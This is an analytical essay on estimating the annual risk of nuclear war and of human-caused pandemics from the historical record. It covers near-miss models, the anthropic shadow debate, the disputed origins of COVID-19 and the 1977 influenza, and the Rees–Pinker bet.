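Baum and colleagues compiled the longest of these lists for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. It accompanies a model of 14 ways nuclear war could begin. In six, a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first during a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, through deliberate or inadvertent escalation. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these start with a false alarm and four with an explosion that was not an act of war. The total rate of nuclear war is the rate of threats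 times the chance that a threat leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one leads to a mistaken retaliation.

They did not put numbers into the model. They wrote that this would have taken "considerable guesswork", because it requires judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. They still think researchers could eventually estimate the probabilities. A simple count of their 60 entries won't do, because the entries differ too much in seriousness. One is the Cuban missile crisis, and another is an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

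### Incidents of unequal danger

Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that different nuclear crises "operate according to different logics", whereas counting every incident equally treats them all like coin tosses. Hellman similarly points out that a cooling pump in a power station either works or fails, while crises vary continuously in danger, and it is often hard to say which of two crises was riskier.

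Breaking escalation into steps helps a little. In a 2008 model that Baum and colleagues describe, Hellman multiplied four numbers: the rate of events that could start a crisis like Cuba (0.06 a year), the chance that such an event becomes a crisis of that kind (one in three), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war. The last two steps have no historical record, so he used a range of 10 to 50 percent for each. The resulting chance of full-scale war from such a crisis is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Even the first two numbers rest on only three events, and one more or fewer would have changed them considerably.

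In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modeled false alarms as a similar sequence of steps, following a warning up the American chain of command to the president. Their study produced both the highest and lowest estimates in Graves's table.

Lundgren, by contrast, weighted each mishap. An ordinary mishap counted as one unit of risk during a crisis and half a unit at a calm time. A false warning of a missile attack counted as five, because leaders might have fifteen minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate. The total was 100 units over 66 years. He counted one case in which a mishap was mistaken for an attack, the 1983 satellite alarm, and combined it with a loose prior to estimate a 1.4 percent chance of such a mistake per unit. After allowing for the chance that a mistake would lead to war, he estimated a 34.9 percent risk of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War, or about 1 percent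 a year.

Without the Petrov incident, that estimate falls by more than half, to 14.6 percent. Lundgren treated the alarm as a mistake by the Soviet command system, which Petrov then misreported as false, contrary to procedure. He recognised that one could equally say Petrov was doing his job. On that view, the system worked and the incident is evidence of safety.

Adding political crises raised Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War to 44.3 percent, or 1.3 percent a year. When he halved or doubled each of his seven main assumptions, whichever lowered the risk, the estimate fell to 7.3 percent. Making the opposite change to each raised it to 91.2 percent. Those extremes correspond to steady rates of about 0.2 and 5.5 percent a year, a range not much narrower than the one the survival record allows by itself.

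### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude from their 13 cases that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". They argue that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying their instructions, and that nobody can count on the next person to do the same. Sagan has long made the similar argument that there are inherent limits to how safe military organisations can make nuclear weapons, however carefully they design their procedures. In a debate with Sagan, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero.

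Tertrais (2017) reviewed many of the same incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He credits the people in charge of the weapons, who with rare exceptions were careful. The historian Francis Gavin, who is also sceptical of nuclear alarm, suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

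The number of near misses can't settle this dispute, because every near miss includes both something that went wrong and something that stopped it. It would be more useful to know how many independent barriers remained each time. If three barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together once in a thousand incidents. If a crisis weakens them so that each fails half the time, all three fail together once in eight.

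The American alarm of November 1979 fits Tertrais's view fairly well. NORAD's computers displayed a major Soviet attack after someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Crews prepared bombers for take-off, but radar and satellites showed no missiles, and the officers assessing the threat ended their conference after six minutes. A launch would have required them to refer the warning to a second conference that included the president, and then the president's order.

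Other incidents suggest that barriers are less independent than they look. In 1961 American commanders lost contact with both NORAD and an early-warning radar in Greenland. Two such failures at once looked like an attack, so they ordered crews to prepare for take-off. A single switch in Colorado had cut both lines because the telephone company had not built the backup circuits it was supposed to. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey confused a passing satellite with a simulated attack on a test tape and reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. The facility that should have warned them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis. The radars that could have checked the report were not operating, so the operators learned it was false when no explosion followed.

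If safeguards have improved, serious incidents should also have become rarer. Lewis and colleagues list four in 1962, two in the 1970s, three in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one that began in 2001. The four in 1962 all belong to the Cuban crisis or its aftermath, and without them there is no clear trend before 2000. The later drop is hard to interpret because governments take decades to release records. In November 1983, for example, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real one. Important documents about the exercise remained secret until 2021.

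The record on learning from mistakes is mixed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and NORAD tightened its standards of evidence after the 1979 alarm. But in 1995 Russian forces went on full alert over a Norwegian research rocket because nobody had passed Norway's advance notice to the radar crews. Moscow had made much the same mistake with the submarines in 1962. In 2007 an American bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base with six nuclear missiles that its crew apparently didn't know were on board. In 2013 the Air Force took 17 officers at the same base off launch duty after a poor inspection.

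In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety argued that the danger had fallen since the Cold War, partly because people had learned from close calls. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist, replied that scholars were still discovering what had happened during the Cuban missile crisis, and that the lessons would help only if the American and Russian presidents had learned them. Samotsvety had started with an earlier estimate of 0.38 percent a year for a nuclear war between the two countries and lowered it. Scoblic would have raised the earlier estimate to 0.65 percent even before Russia invaded Ukraine, because arms control had broken down.

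### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Estimates of the risk vary widely even for the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented near miss. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, more than thirty times Bundy's later estimate for nuclear war, which was at most one in a hundred. Kennedy also gave different odds on different days.

The peaceful end of the crisis does little to show whether Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate of the risk of war was more accurate. The chance of peace was 67 percent on Kennedy's lower figure and 99 percent on Bundy's, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in Bundy's favour, or about 2 using Kennedy's upper figure.

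Lundgren treated both men's figures as estimates of nuclear war and averaged Bundy's 1 percent with the middle of Kennedy's range to get 21.3 percent. He then assumed that nuclear war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that such a provocation would have led to nuclear war half the time. Since no such provocation occurred, he lowered the estimate to 11.5 percent. A simpler calculation starts with even odds that either Bundy or the middle of Kennedy's range was right. Updating only on the absence of war raises the probability that Bundy was right to 63 percent and makes the average estimate of the danger 16 percent. If we also use Lundgren's assumptions about provocation and the fact that none occurred, the average falls to about 7 percent. The answer therefore depends on how we represent the initial uncertainty and which facts about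 the crisis we count as evidence.

This disagreement over one crisis can affect the estimated risk of war more than all the other incidents on a list combined. Suppose that Cuba was one of 16 incidents in 69 years and that each of the other 15 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to war. The average risk is then 0.5 percent a year with Kennedy's lower figure for Cuba, and less than 0.04 percent with Bundy's.

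Later discoveries have not closed the gap. American commanders in 1962 did not know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo, and the best-known accounts of what happened on board appeared in 2002, fourteen years after Bundy gave his estimate of one in a hundred. That estimate looks too low if Arkhipov stopped a launch, but the incident gives little reason to change it if the communications officer was right that nobody was about to fire.

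## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

In the estimates so far, years without nuclear war count as ordinary evidence, like years without a burst pipe. But unlike a burst pipe, a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to notice it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the period was, so some people conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk.

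Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this objection its best-known form. They argued that survivors' records understate the risk of any event that would have left no survivors. They called the range of events that survivors cannot find in their past the "anthropic shadow". ("Anthropic" reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that observers exist.) They wrote mostly about natural disasters. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater, so in their view the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these impacts are rare. They mentioned nuclear war only in a list of human-made threats, and thought people could learn little about most of those from deep history. Later writers applied the idea to the Cold War.

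### A catastrophe that leaves observers with probability Q

The model has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens during some past period, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. People exist today either because there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Given that people exist, the chance that their past contains a catastrophe is therefore

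PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković and colleagues considered a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Given that humans survived, the formula puts the chance that an eruption happened at 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. The real chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, and they called this factor the overconfidence of anyone who relies on the record. The factor grows without limit as Q, the chance of survival, approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they concluded, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

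To apply the model to nuclear war, suppose the chance of war during a period such as the Cold War was 50 percent under a dangerous hypothesis and 5 percent under a safe one. If we ignore the problem of survival, the probability of peace was 50 percent under the dangerous hypothesis and 95 percent under the safe one. The likelihood ratio is 1.9 in favour of the safe hypothesis, which raises its probability from 50 to 66 percent.

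If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, and we take our own existence as given, then we are certain to find no nuclear war in our past under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of nuclear war is not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

If a nuclear war would have left observers 90 percent of the time, peace is still almost as strong evidence for the safe hypothesis as it would be if we ignored the need for observers. Given that people exist, the probability of peace is 0.5/0.95, or 0.526, on the dangerous hypothesis and 0.95/0.995, or 0.955, on the safe one. The ratio is 1.81, which raises the probability of the safe hypothesis to 64 percent, compared with 66 percent without conditioning on people existing. So even if the anthropic shadow is real, it weakens the evidence only slightly unless the catastrophe would probably have left nobody.

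### Existence as evidence

The main reply is that these calculations leave out half of the evidence. They take existence as given and ask only what peace adds to it. But people were more likely to be here at all if the safe hypothesis is true. When every war is fatal, the probability that anyone exists afterwards is 0.95 on the safe hypothesis and 0.5 on the dangerous one, so existence alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Counting both pieces of evidence always restores the original figure:

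| Chance that a war leaves observers (Q) | Peace given existence, dangerous | Peace given existence, safe | Ratio from peace | Ratio from existence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.955 | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.995 | 1.09 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

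The probability of existing is 1 − P + PQ, and the probability of peace given existence is (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). Their product is 1 − P, which does not depend on Q.

The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. The question is also unsettled in other fields. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), on whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, relies on counting existence as evidence. It lists the opposite view, that existence should be taken as given, as one of the three main objections to its argument. The case for that view is that nobody could have observed their own nonexistence.

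One good test is which view leads to better decisions. Imagine 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50 percent risk of nuclear war per period, and 1,000 safe ones, each with a 5 percent risk. Any nuclear war kills everyone on the planet, so after one period about 500 dangerous planets and 950 safe ones still have people. The survivors must then either keep their present arrangements for another period or switch to new ones with a known 25 percent risk of war. Those who think survival is no evidence will put their present risk at 27.5 percent, the average of 50 and 5, and switch. Those who count it as evidence will put the risk at 20.5 percent and stay. About 1,150 planets survive the second period if everyone stays, compared with about 1,090 if everyone switches. Someone writing the survivors' instructions in advance, without knowing which kind of planet they would live on, should therefore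 tell them to treat survival as evidence.

Rose (2024) shared the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* in a forum post of the same name, and Will Howard raised an objection in the comments. He described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and a red ball means extinction. Everyone who lasts long enough to face a decision has seen no red balls, so he expected ordinary updating to make them all overconfident. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection. Unlucky players do drop out, but more players survive with the safer jars, and the usual calculation already accounts for that.

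### Thomas's argument

The paper they were discussing has the most careful version of the reply. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares four cases and argues that nothing important changes from one to the next:

1. Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads he sees.
2. Jacob's dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads. This time she never barks. Once Jacob knows how many heads there were, the chance of her staying quiet is the same whatever the coin's bias, so her silence adds nothing.
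3. Jill lives on Mars and studies eruptions on Earth, each of which has a known chance of ending life there. None has. An eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so Jill should estimate the eruption rate just as Jacob estimates the bias of the coin.
4. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Whatever the eruption rate, someone who knew only that he or she was one of the two should think each equally likely. Learning which one is therefore no evidence about the rate, and Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

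Many people will object to the last step because Jill could have found a dead Earth and Jack could not. Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what other evidence they might have had. In his example, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally this tells her almost nothing about small fish, which would have slipped through. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

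The comparison with the dog also suggests that death is not a special case. Burock (2025) argues more generally, in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, that the same reasoning applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, whether or not they are observers.

Thomas can also explain where the factor of 5.5 comes from. If eruptions have a 50 percent chance per generation and 90 percent of them are fatal, survivors will typically find about one eruption in eleven generations. But finding one eruption in eleven generations is still evidence for a rate of one in eleven over a rate of 50 percent. Among histories with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate. However, the chance of having survivors after eleven generations is 39 percent at the lower rate and 0.14 percent at the higher one, a ratio of about 280 in favour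 of the lower rate. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips.

Thomas regards the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. A reader's comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* raised a similar difficulty. The reader understood why people who exist are less likely to have a catastrophe in their past, but not how this would produce an anthropic shadow.

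### Which observers to count

Thomas's argument is probably weakest in the step from Jacob's dog to Jill. A fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever live. Thomas says Jill should match her expectations to the known chances, as people do with coin tosses. He admits that this is a theoretical choice and that some rules for reasoning about one's place among possible observers conflict with it.

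Two such rules dominate the debate. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers. This amounts to picking a possible world according to its prior probability, then picking one observer at random within it. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, so a world with twice as many observers becomes twice as likely.

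Under both rules, there is no shadow in the simplest version of the nuclear example. In that version, one generation lives before the dangerous period, and an equally large one lives after it unless a war kills everyone.

With self-sampling, the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The chance of finding yourself in the later generation is 0.5 × ½, or 0.25, on the dangerous hypothesis and 0.95 × ½, or 0.475, on the safe one, which favours the safe hypothesis by a factor of 1.9. With self-indication, the safe hypothesis starts ahead by 1.3 to 1 because it implies more people on average (1.95 generations instead of 1.5). Finding yourself in the later generation then favours it by a further factor of only 1.46, since the starting odds already include part of the evidence. The two factors multiply to 1.9, the same result as with self-sampling.

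A commenter called trammell made a similar calculation on Rose's thread and also found that the rules agreed. To get the full shadow, he had to invent another rule, under which people first take their place in time as given, then consider only the worlds where someone is alive at that time, while keeping their original odds on the hypotheses. He didn't think anyone endorsed this rule.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out on the same thread that the rules can disagree if there are other inhabited planets. Suppose there are a great many planets like the one in the example, either all dangerous or all safe. Self-indication still gives a ratio of 1.9. With self-sampling, the ratio depends on the share of all observers who live in later generations, which is 33 percent if the planets are dangerous and 49 percent if they are safe. The ratio falls to 1.46, and the probability that they are safe rises to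 only 59 percent.

Trammell attributed this difference, which looks like a partial shadow, to the doomsday argument. According to that argument, people should expect the total number of humans who will ever live to be fairly small, because otherwise they would be living surprisingly early. The odds fit his explanation. With self-sampling, people in the earlier generation would already lean towards danger, with odds of 0.77 to 1 on the safe hypothesis. The later generation's odds are 1.46 to 1, which is 1.9 times as high, so survival has counted in full as evidence, but from a more pessimistic starting point.

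The full shadow returns if people apply self-sampling to a narrower group, or "reference class". If only people who live after the dangerous period count, and all the planets are equally dangerous, everyone who counts finds peace on either hypothesis and the ratio is 1. Toby Crisford, who argued against the shadow before Thomas did, also found that he could get it only by assuming many worlds and "a strange and difficult-to-define observer reference class". Even with the narrower class, the full shadow does not return if some planets are dangerous and others safe. If there were equally many of each to begin with, survivors on safe planets would outnumber survivors on dangerous ones by 1.9 to 1, so a survivor should still think her own planet is probably safe.

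There is no agreed way to choose the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which is about the search for life in the universe, describes this as a problem for many attempts to formalise such reasoning. It proposes conditioning on all the evidence a person has, including memories. A narrow class that leaves out everyone who lived before the danger needs independent justification, and nobody in the debate seems to have a good one.

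### What defenders of the shadow can still say

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) offers three replies to the claim that the self-indication assumption cancels the anthropic shadow. One is that every habitable planet may share some minimum level of danger. Asteroid impacts, for example, may have been necessary for intelligent life, since they probably created the Moon and ended the age of the dinosaurs. If no safe planets exist, survival can't be evidence of living on one. This is correct, but it shows only that survival can't distinguish between hypotheses under which it is equally likely.

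Turchin also imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1 percent chance of surviving and ten that are certain to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets survive, so most of the survivors are dangerous. But survival still lowers the odds that a planet is dangerous by a factor of 100, from 1,000:1 to 10:1, which is the full effect implied by the difference in survival rates. The example shows that a strong enough prior can outweigh the evidence from survival, which nobody in this dispute denies.

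His remaining reply is that more dangerous regions may also be more habitable. In a crowded part of a galaxy, for instance, life might spread more easily between stars, but impacts might also be more frequent. If dangerous regions start with many more observers, a rule that favours large populations will also favour those regions. This could matter for asteroids, but it is harder to see why it would matter for nuclear war, unless the traits that make a species numerous also make it warlike.

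Turchin worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility. An overdue catastrophe may be like an overinflated balloon that a small human action could burst, and people who trust their long record of survival would not know how close it was. His main example is runaway global warming. This concern doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow, because a long quiet record under old conditions is weak evidence about new ones, whether or not anyone could have died.

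The idea of the shadow is still in use, and *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applies it to world politics. A commenter called Ape in the coat replied that this was belief in magic under another name, and compared it to a psychic power that protects civilisation from extinction. That would be a fair criticism of anyone who expects past luck to continue, since if survivors were merely lucky, their luck does not protect them in the future.

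### Which wars the record could hide

How much this matters for nuclear weapons depends on how many people a war would kill. If a war is certain to leave survivors, Q is 1, so the original model has no shadow. A more cautious approach is to define Q as the share of people left alive, since a person might take his own survival as given, not just humanity's.

A regional nuclear war, for example between India and Pakistan, could kill tens of millions of people and still leave about 99 percent of humanity alive. With Q at 0.99, the likelihood ratio in the running example is 1.89 instead of 1.90. People in most countries would remember such a war, just as they remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence.

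A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 830 million people today. Q is then 0.9, and the ratio is 1.81 even if we accept the shadow completely. The shadow also has little effect on the actual record. Over the 81 years since Nagasaki, it would lower the likelihood ratio between annual rates of 0.1 and 1 percent from 2.07 to 1.93.

Turchin agrees that the effect should not be strong for nuclear war, because such a war is unlikely to kill everyone. He adds that it would probably destroy civilisation and leave fewer scientists to discuss the question, so people who discuss it should expect to live in a world that has had no nuclear war. If the war left only a tenth of those scientists and we counted nobody else, Q would be 0.1 and the ratio from peace would fall to 1.09. But there is little reason to count only scientists, because a surviving farmer could also tell that a nuclear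 war had happened.

The dispute makes a large difference only for extinction. The clearest case is an event that nobody could survive, such as the vacuum of space decaying into a lower-energy state, which would destroy the Earth and everything near it. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were unlikely to trigger this, because the Earth had survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues rejected the argument because it relied on survival as evidence.

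Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's age. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they estimated that the events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas argues that they should also have counted survival itself, which raises the minimum to about 4.5 billion years, still less than twice the earlier figure.

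Extinction by nuclear war is a less extreme case because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. If one in ten would kill everyone, then Q for nuclear war in general is 0.9, and the absence of any nuclear war is almost as good evidence of how rarely such wars begin as it would be without the shadow. Selection also cannot hide the near misses, since people lived through them. But even without the shadow, the absence of war would be no evidence about what share of nuclear wars would kill everyone.

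## The shorter and less certain record for engineered pandemics

The record for engineered pandemics is harder to read than the nuclear one because people disagree about when it starts and whether any have happened. A nuclear explosion over a city is easy to recognise, but scientists can argue for years about whether a pandemic that killed millions of people began in a laboratory or in an animal.

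The number of engineered pandemics depends partly on how they are defined. An attacker could release a pathogen on purpose, or a laboratory could lose control of a virus that its researchers had altered. A natural virus could also escape from a laboratory freezer, which would not be an engineered pandemic but could kill just as many people. Forecasters usually group all these cases as human-caused epidemics and count those that kill more than 100,000 people.

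### When the danger began

Several governments had biological weapons programmes by the end of the Second World War, so the danger from states goes back at least to 1945. The danger from genetic engineering began in 1973, when biologists in California first grew bacteria carrying spliced DNA. In 2002 researchers in New York built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, so making a virus no longer required a sample of it. These possible starting dates span 57 years, whereas the first three for the nuclear count fall within a decade.

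The number of people who could cause a catastrophe has also grown. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an essay written with Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees points out that a nuclear weapon requires elaborate and conspicuous equipment, while biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that also has ordinary purposes. Many hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous pathogens. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, with a 90 percent range from 23,000 to 405,000.

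Even if more people become able to carry out a biological attack, the number who attempt one may not rise. A biosecurity reading list from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises two opposing views. Kadlec treats the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state-linked research as a security problem that could have mass consequences. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus reply that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead governments to start new weapons programmes.

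### Programmes, accidents and attacks

Japan used biological weapons in China before and during the Second World War, and some estimates of the deaths run into the hundreds of thousands. A count that starts after 1945 leaves those attacks out, just as the nuclear count leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. So governments have wanted these weapons, but no government is known to have started an epidemic with one since 1945. Rees and Pinker suggest one reason is that nobody can predict where a contagious pathogen will spread.

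Small groups have also attempted biological attacks. A religious sect in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 but killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts in the 1990s and turned to nerve gas. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Accidents have killed more people than these biological attacks. An anthrax leak from a Soviet military site killed at least 66 people in 1979. In 2007 a leak from a British research site caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock.

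This history is difficult to turn into a rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and notes that the few known cases involved very different attackers, pathogens and methods. Analysts of biological attacks have to estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed, and they have almost nothing to check the estimate against, whereas analysts of cyberattacks have breach reports. Small accidents are more common, but they present the same difficulty as nuclear near misses, because estimating the danger from them requires knowing how often an escape becomes an epidemic.

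### Two outbreaks of disputed origin

The H1N1 strain of influenza stopped circulating among people in 1957. In 1977 it reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they circulate, yet the 1977 virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Most virologists infer that it had been kept frozen and that either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial released it. In 1978, scientists writing in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* excluded a laboratory source because the laboratories concerned had either never kept the virus or not worked with it for a long time. No government has accepted responsibility. A commonly cited but rough estimate is that 700,000 people died, which would make this a large human-caused epidemic, although nobody had engineered the virus.

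Official positions on the origin of COVID-19 conflict. An expert panel convened by the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that "the weight of available evidence" suggests the virus spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The panel considered deliberate manipulation of the virus "largely unsupported", Health Policy Watch reported. WHO (2025) still kept every hypothesis open because China had not shared hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Neither the WHO nor the panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. In February 2026, 23 of the panel's 27 original members restated their position in *Nature*, writing that most of the peer-reviewed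 evidence supports an animal origin but that nobody can be certain without more data (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026, *COVID's origins*).

The American government instead leans toward a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. According to Fortune (2025), the agency based this on a new analysis of existing intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of steering intelligence agencies away from American-funded coronavirus research (Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*).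 Even if the accusation is true, it is only indirect evidence of the virus's origin.

The table gives the annual rate of human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, estimated with Jeffreys' prior for a continuous rate. The estimate is the number of events plus one half, divided by the number of years.

| Outbreaks counted | From 1945 (81 years) | From 1973 (53 years) | From 2002 (24 years) |
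|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 1977 influenza only | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| COVID-19 only | 1.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Both | 3.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest. For the nuclear record, moving the start date from 1945 to 1991 with the same prior only about doubles the estimate.

Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory can count it as 0.2 of an event. If the record starts in 1973 and leaves out the 1977 influenza, the estimate is then 0.7/53, or 1.3 percent a year. With a 60 percent chance, the estimate is 2.1 percent a year.

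But beliefs about the rate also affect beliefs about the origin. Suppose natural pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 begin at a rate of 1 percent a year. Before looking at any evidence from Wuhan, someone who thinks the rate for human-caused ones is 0.3 percent should give a new pandemic that deadly a 23 percent chance of being human-caused (0.3 divided by 1.3). Someone who thinks the rate is 0.03 percent should start at 3 percent. These two people could agree about all the evidence from Wuhan and still disagree about the origin. If each cited their conclusion about the origin as support for the rate they started with, they would be counting their prior twice.

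### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees, who had been writing about these dangers since 2002, predicted on the website Long Bets that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Pinker bet against him in 2017 for a stake of $400, with the winnings going to charity.

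Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He worried about disturbed individuals as well as organised terrorists, and thought governments would enforce biotechnology rules no better than they enforce drug laws. He also argued that years of steady progress are a poor guide to a risk that consists mostly of rare, extreme events. Pinker replied that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts their judgment of the odds, and that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". He added that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and that mishaps, defections and surveillance tend to defeat complicated plots.

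COVID-19 caused well over a million casualties, so the bet depended only on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence. According to Ridley, a science writer who favours the laboratory explanation, they settled in 2022 on a rule that Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (Tamay, in *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*), for which the community forecast was at one point 3 percent.

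By December 2024 Ridley could find no agency on the list that had taken that view. Most had expressed no opinion, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) wrote that "my winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question". He had told Ridley that he was uncertain but would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself even though he was about to win. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. The CIA announced its new assessment weeks after the deadline, but it would not have counted even if it had come earlier, because the CIA is not a health agency.

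The bet would have been a weak test of the risk even if the origin had been clear. If Rees had been betting only for money, at equal stakes, he would have needed to think the event more likely than not. Over the period from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2020, that implies a rate of about 20 percent a year. He said he fervently hoped to lose, so he may not have believed the rate was that high. Three and a half years without such an event would have been good evidence against a rate of 20 percent, but almost no help in distinguishing between lower rates. The chance of no such event in that time is 97 percent at a rate of 1 percent a year and 99.7 percent at 0.1 percent a year.

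### The sizes of epidemics

Natural epidemics are much better documented than human-caused ones, and their sizes are heavy-tailed. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They then applied the method they had used for wars to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and estimated a shape parameter of 1.62 and a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million.

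The shape parameter is close to the 1.59 they found for wars, but far less certain. Its standard error is 0.52, four times the one for wars, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, at or below which the average would be infinite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reports that a different curve, the lognormal distribution, fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law fitted to those with more than about 33,000 deaths gives very similar results over most of the range, but a higher probability for the most extreme epidemics.

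In a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Marco Marani and colleagues studied epidemics since 1600. They measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic, and also found a power-law tail. Epidemics ten times as intense were about a fifth as common. But the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza also varied, from about 0.3 to 1.9 percent. In recent years it was near the bottom of that range. They estimated that new diseases spreading from animals could triple the chance of extreme epidemics in the coming decades.

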